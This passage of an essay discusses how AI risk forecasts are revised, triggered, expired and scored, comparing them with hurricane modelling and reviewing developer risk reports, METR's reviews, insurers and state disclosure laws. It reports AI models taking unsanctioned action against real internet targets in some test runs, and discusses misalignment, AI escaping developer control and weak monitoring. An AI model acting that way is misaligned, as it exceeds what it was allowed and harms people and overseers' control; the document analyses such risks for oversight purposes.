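RMS replaced one number with another in 2006, and outsiders could not tell how much of the change came from evidence. An AI forecaster can avoid this by publishing the baseline and the adjusted figure side by side, as Florida now requires for climate-adjusted hurricane models. In the example above, the baseline is the twelve-year average of 3.0 incidents a year, and the adjusted figure is 7.4.

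Giving two figures does let people pick the one that suits them. Reinsurers priced with the higher hurricane rate, while state regulators held homeowners' insurers to the lower one. The gravest harms may also have no baseline. Murray and colleagues can start from the cyberattacks that people carry out without AI, but an AI system escaping its developer's control has no equivalent. In that case the forecaster should leave the baseline blank, because a zero would look like evidence of safety.

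The forecaster should also give a reason for the gap that others can check. For example, the reason might be that companies began letting agents make payments without approval two years ago, and that these payments account for nearly all the new incidents. Others need the reason to know when to remove the adjustment, which they could do if companies ended the practice.

The reason for a revision may be secret, like most of the evidence behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace of research. There is a serious argument for secrecy, because publishing a research method might increase the hazard being assessed. METR partly addressed the secrecy problem with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

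In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators. She thinks companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Readers most need to see the evidence for themselves in such cases.

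Next, the forecaster should name in advance the test results that will force a revision. Otherwise a developer can always find a reason to call a surprising score unimportant. Murray and colleagues show what such a rule could look like, with a score above a set level implying 90% confidence that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cautions that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not measures of risk. A score should therefore start a recalculation, which may leave the estimate unchanged.

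Test-based triggers quickly stop being useful, because a trigger tied to a test that every new model passes provides no information. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. By February, Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of the company's tests for automated research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's rating then rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

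Developers can also change the trigger. Anthropic's August report includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out a critic's complaint that the company's latest safety policy gave up its earlier commitments to slow or stop on its own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the changes as necessary flexibility. He has a point, because a threshold written two years ago may measure the wrong thing. But a developer that changes a threshold could still report, for one more period, whether its models had crossed the old one, so that readers could see whether the change mattered.

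Estimates also need an expiry date, which forecasters can calculate from the hazard's growth rate. If the hazard grows by a factor of g a year, it grows by a factor of f in ln(f)/ln(g) years. A forecaster who will tolerate a hazard 25% above the estimate (f = 1.25) can keep the estimate for 2.3 years if the hazard grows by 10% a year, about four months if it doubles each year, and 35 days if it grows tenfold each year.

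Some existing assessments could not meet the shorter deadlines. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for its study of research speed. The August report covered models as of July 15 and appeared on August 14. METR's review of its misalignment section came on October 20, 97 days after the July cutoff. A hazard that doubles every year would have grown by 20% in that time.

Short deadlines also make estimates fluctuate more, and RMS rejected one-season forecasts for that reason. An expiry date can give false comfort if a much stronger model appears the day after someone signs the estimate. Anthropic's first attempt limited its estimate by scope instead of by date. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records the company's argument that its finding would also apply to future models within stated limits. That works if the limits track what drives the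 hazard. Using both is safer, because the estimate then lapses on the date or when a model exceeds the limits, whichever comes first.

In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) favoured assessing a whole company periodically over assessing a single model when it is publicly released. This seems right for misalignment, because companies use models internally before releasing them and never release some of them.

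The last step is to score the estimates. Suppose next year brings 8 incidents. With the likelihood ratio used for hurricane landfalls, the odds in favour of 7.4 over 3.0 are

(7.4/3.0)^8 × e^(−4.4)

or about 17 to 1, so one year would nearly settle the matter. Rare disasters are much harder to score. Telling a hazard of 1% a year from one of 2% would take 800 to 1,000 years to reach odds of 20 to 1. Forecasters can score themselves on common incidents and near misses, but the 2022 tournament found almost no link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk.

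A forecast can also prompt people to act in ways that make it wrong. If a forecast of 7.4 incidents persuades companies to restrict their agents and only 3 occur, the forecast looks inaccurate even though it helped prevent some. The forecaster should therefore state which safeguards the figure assumes, so that whoever scores it later can check whether they changed.

All of this requires numerical estimates. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of tenfold damage is easy to compare with the next year's losses, while a prediction of a "significant" increase is hard to prove wrong. Aviation standards can be very specific. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. A precise AI figure could look better founded than it is, as the decimals of the hurricane models did,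 so it should be published with a wide range.

### Developers' own reports

The companies that build the models currently make most of the revisions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible" as of summer 2025. Full reports followed in February and August 2026.

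In its August report, Anthropic raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The main one occurred during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to ai.rud.is, AI models took unsanctioned action against real targets on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, and Claude Mythos 5 took most of those actions. Anthropic made the change although it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low".

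This resembles the adjustment in the procedure above, which has an old figure, a new one and a stated reason. The change was also sensible, because an argument that such behaviour is very unlikely deserves less trust after the behaviour has occurred. But neither label has a number attached, so nobody can tell whether the estimated risk rose by 10% or tenfold, or score the estimate later.

A developer gains a good deal from a low risk estimate, which can let it release products sooner, spend less on safeguards and reassure investors. Anthropic, for example, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. A high estimate can also help by advertising the models' capabilities and strengthening the case for rules that smaller rivals might struggle to meet. The companies have sometimes acted against their immediate interest. OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after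 the incidents of 2026, and Anthropic said it did not plan to release "Model 2", the strongest model in the August report. Axios noted that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

### METR's reviews

METR is the closest equivalent in AI to Florida's reviewers, although it has no legal powers. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February report in May and found that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research.

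Five months later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August rating on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the catastrophic risk from misalignment was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which made its monitoring look weaker to them than the published evidence suggested.

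Whether the low rating holds for later models depends on why the risk was low. If safeguards had kept it low, the estimate might hold for the next model too. If the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, that protection shrinks with every improvement, and the growing-hazard calculation applies almost directly. METR's agreement with Anthropic therefore covers the models of July 2026 and gives little assurance about those of 2027.

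Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR has incentives too, though weaker ones than RMS, whose clients paid for the hurricane forecast. METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR depends on the companies for access, which gives it a reason to avoid harsh findings. But alarming findings may help it raise money from its supporters, who worry about AI risk. METR hasn't closely followed either incentive, since it has agreed with Anthropic's low ratings while criticising the arguments for them.

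METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Covering several companies let METR compare them, which it could not do by reviewing one company's report. Access to several companies would also make METR less dependent on any one of them.

### Insurers

An insurer expresses its estimate by setting a price or refusing to cover the risk. Verisk, the hurricane modeller, also drafts standard policy wording, and its forms have let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026. Some insurers price AI losses. In 2018, for example, Munich Re began selling cover for AI systems that fail to perform as promised.

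An exclusion is weak evidence of how likely an insurer thinks a loss is. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of an AI-related claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten, and more than twenty would be very unusual. If all the customers use the same model and one fault would affect them all, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average is ten either way, but the second portfolio could bankrupt the insurer, as Hurricane Andrew bankrupted insurers with too many houses in one place. An insurer that does not know which portfolio it has may refuse the business even if it thinks the average loss is small.

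AI insurers, like hurricane insurers, benefit from a high risk estimate when they set premiums and from a low one when they buy reinsurance. Most policies last a year, so insurers' estimates already have an expiry date. But premiums can reflect only losses that someone could claim for, so they would leave out most of the harm from a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the insurers.

### Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

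State laws are starting to produce the record that forecasters lack. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

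These laws will also distort the incident counts. If the share of incidents that companies report rises from 40% to 80% when a law takes effect, the recorded number doubles even if the hazard hasn't changed. Anyone who puts the new counts into the mixing formula without correcting for this will find a jump and give the old years almost no weight. The laws would help forecasters more if they also required companies to publish the task counts needed to calculate a rate.

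Fines for late reports push companies to report doubtful cases, while bad publicity pushes them to define incidents narrowly. Companies also try to shape the laws. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. According to Mowshowitz, a later Anthropic draft of a federal bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. Officials have interests as well, since a high figure supports a request for more powers and staff, and a low one helps them avoid a fight with a large industry.

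Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model the risk, independent experts audit the models and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand. The audits in Illinois come closest to the second step. But Jackson and colleagues found that SB 53 and the European Union's AI rules call for risk assessments and leave the method largely undefined. The European code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods without saying what they are. Florida's reviewers could fault the RMS panel in 2007 because they had written standards to judge it by, and an auditor in Illinois will need written standards too.
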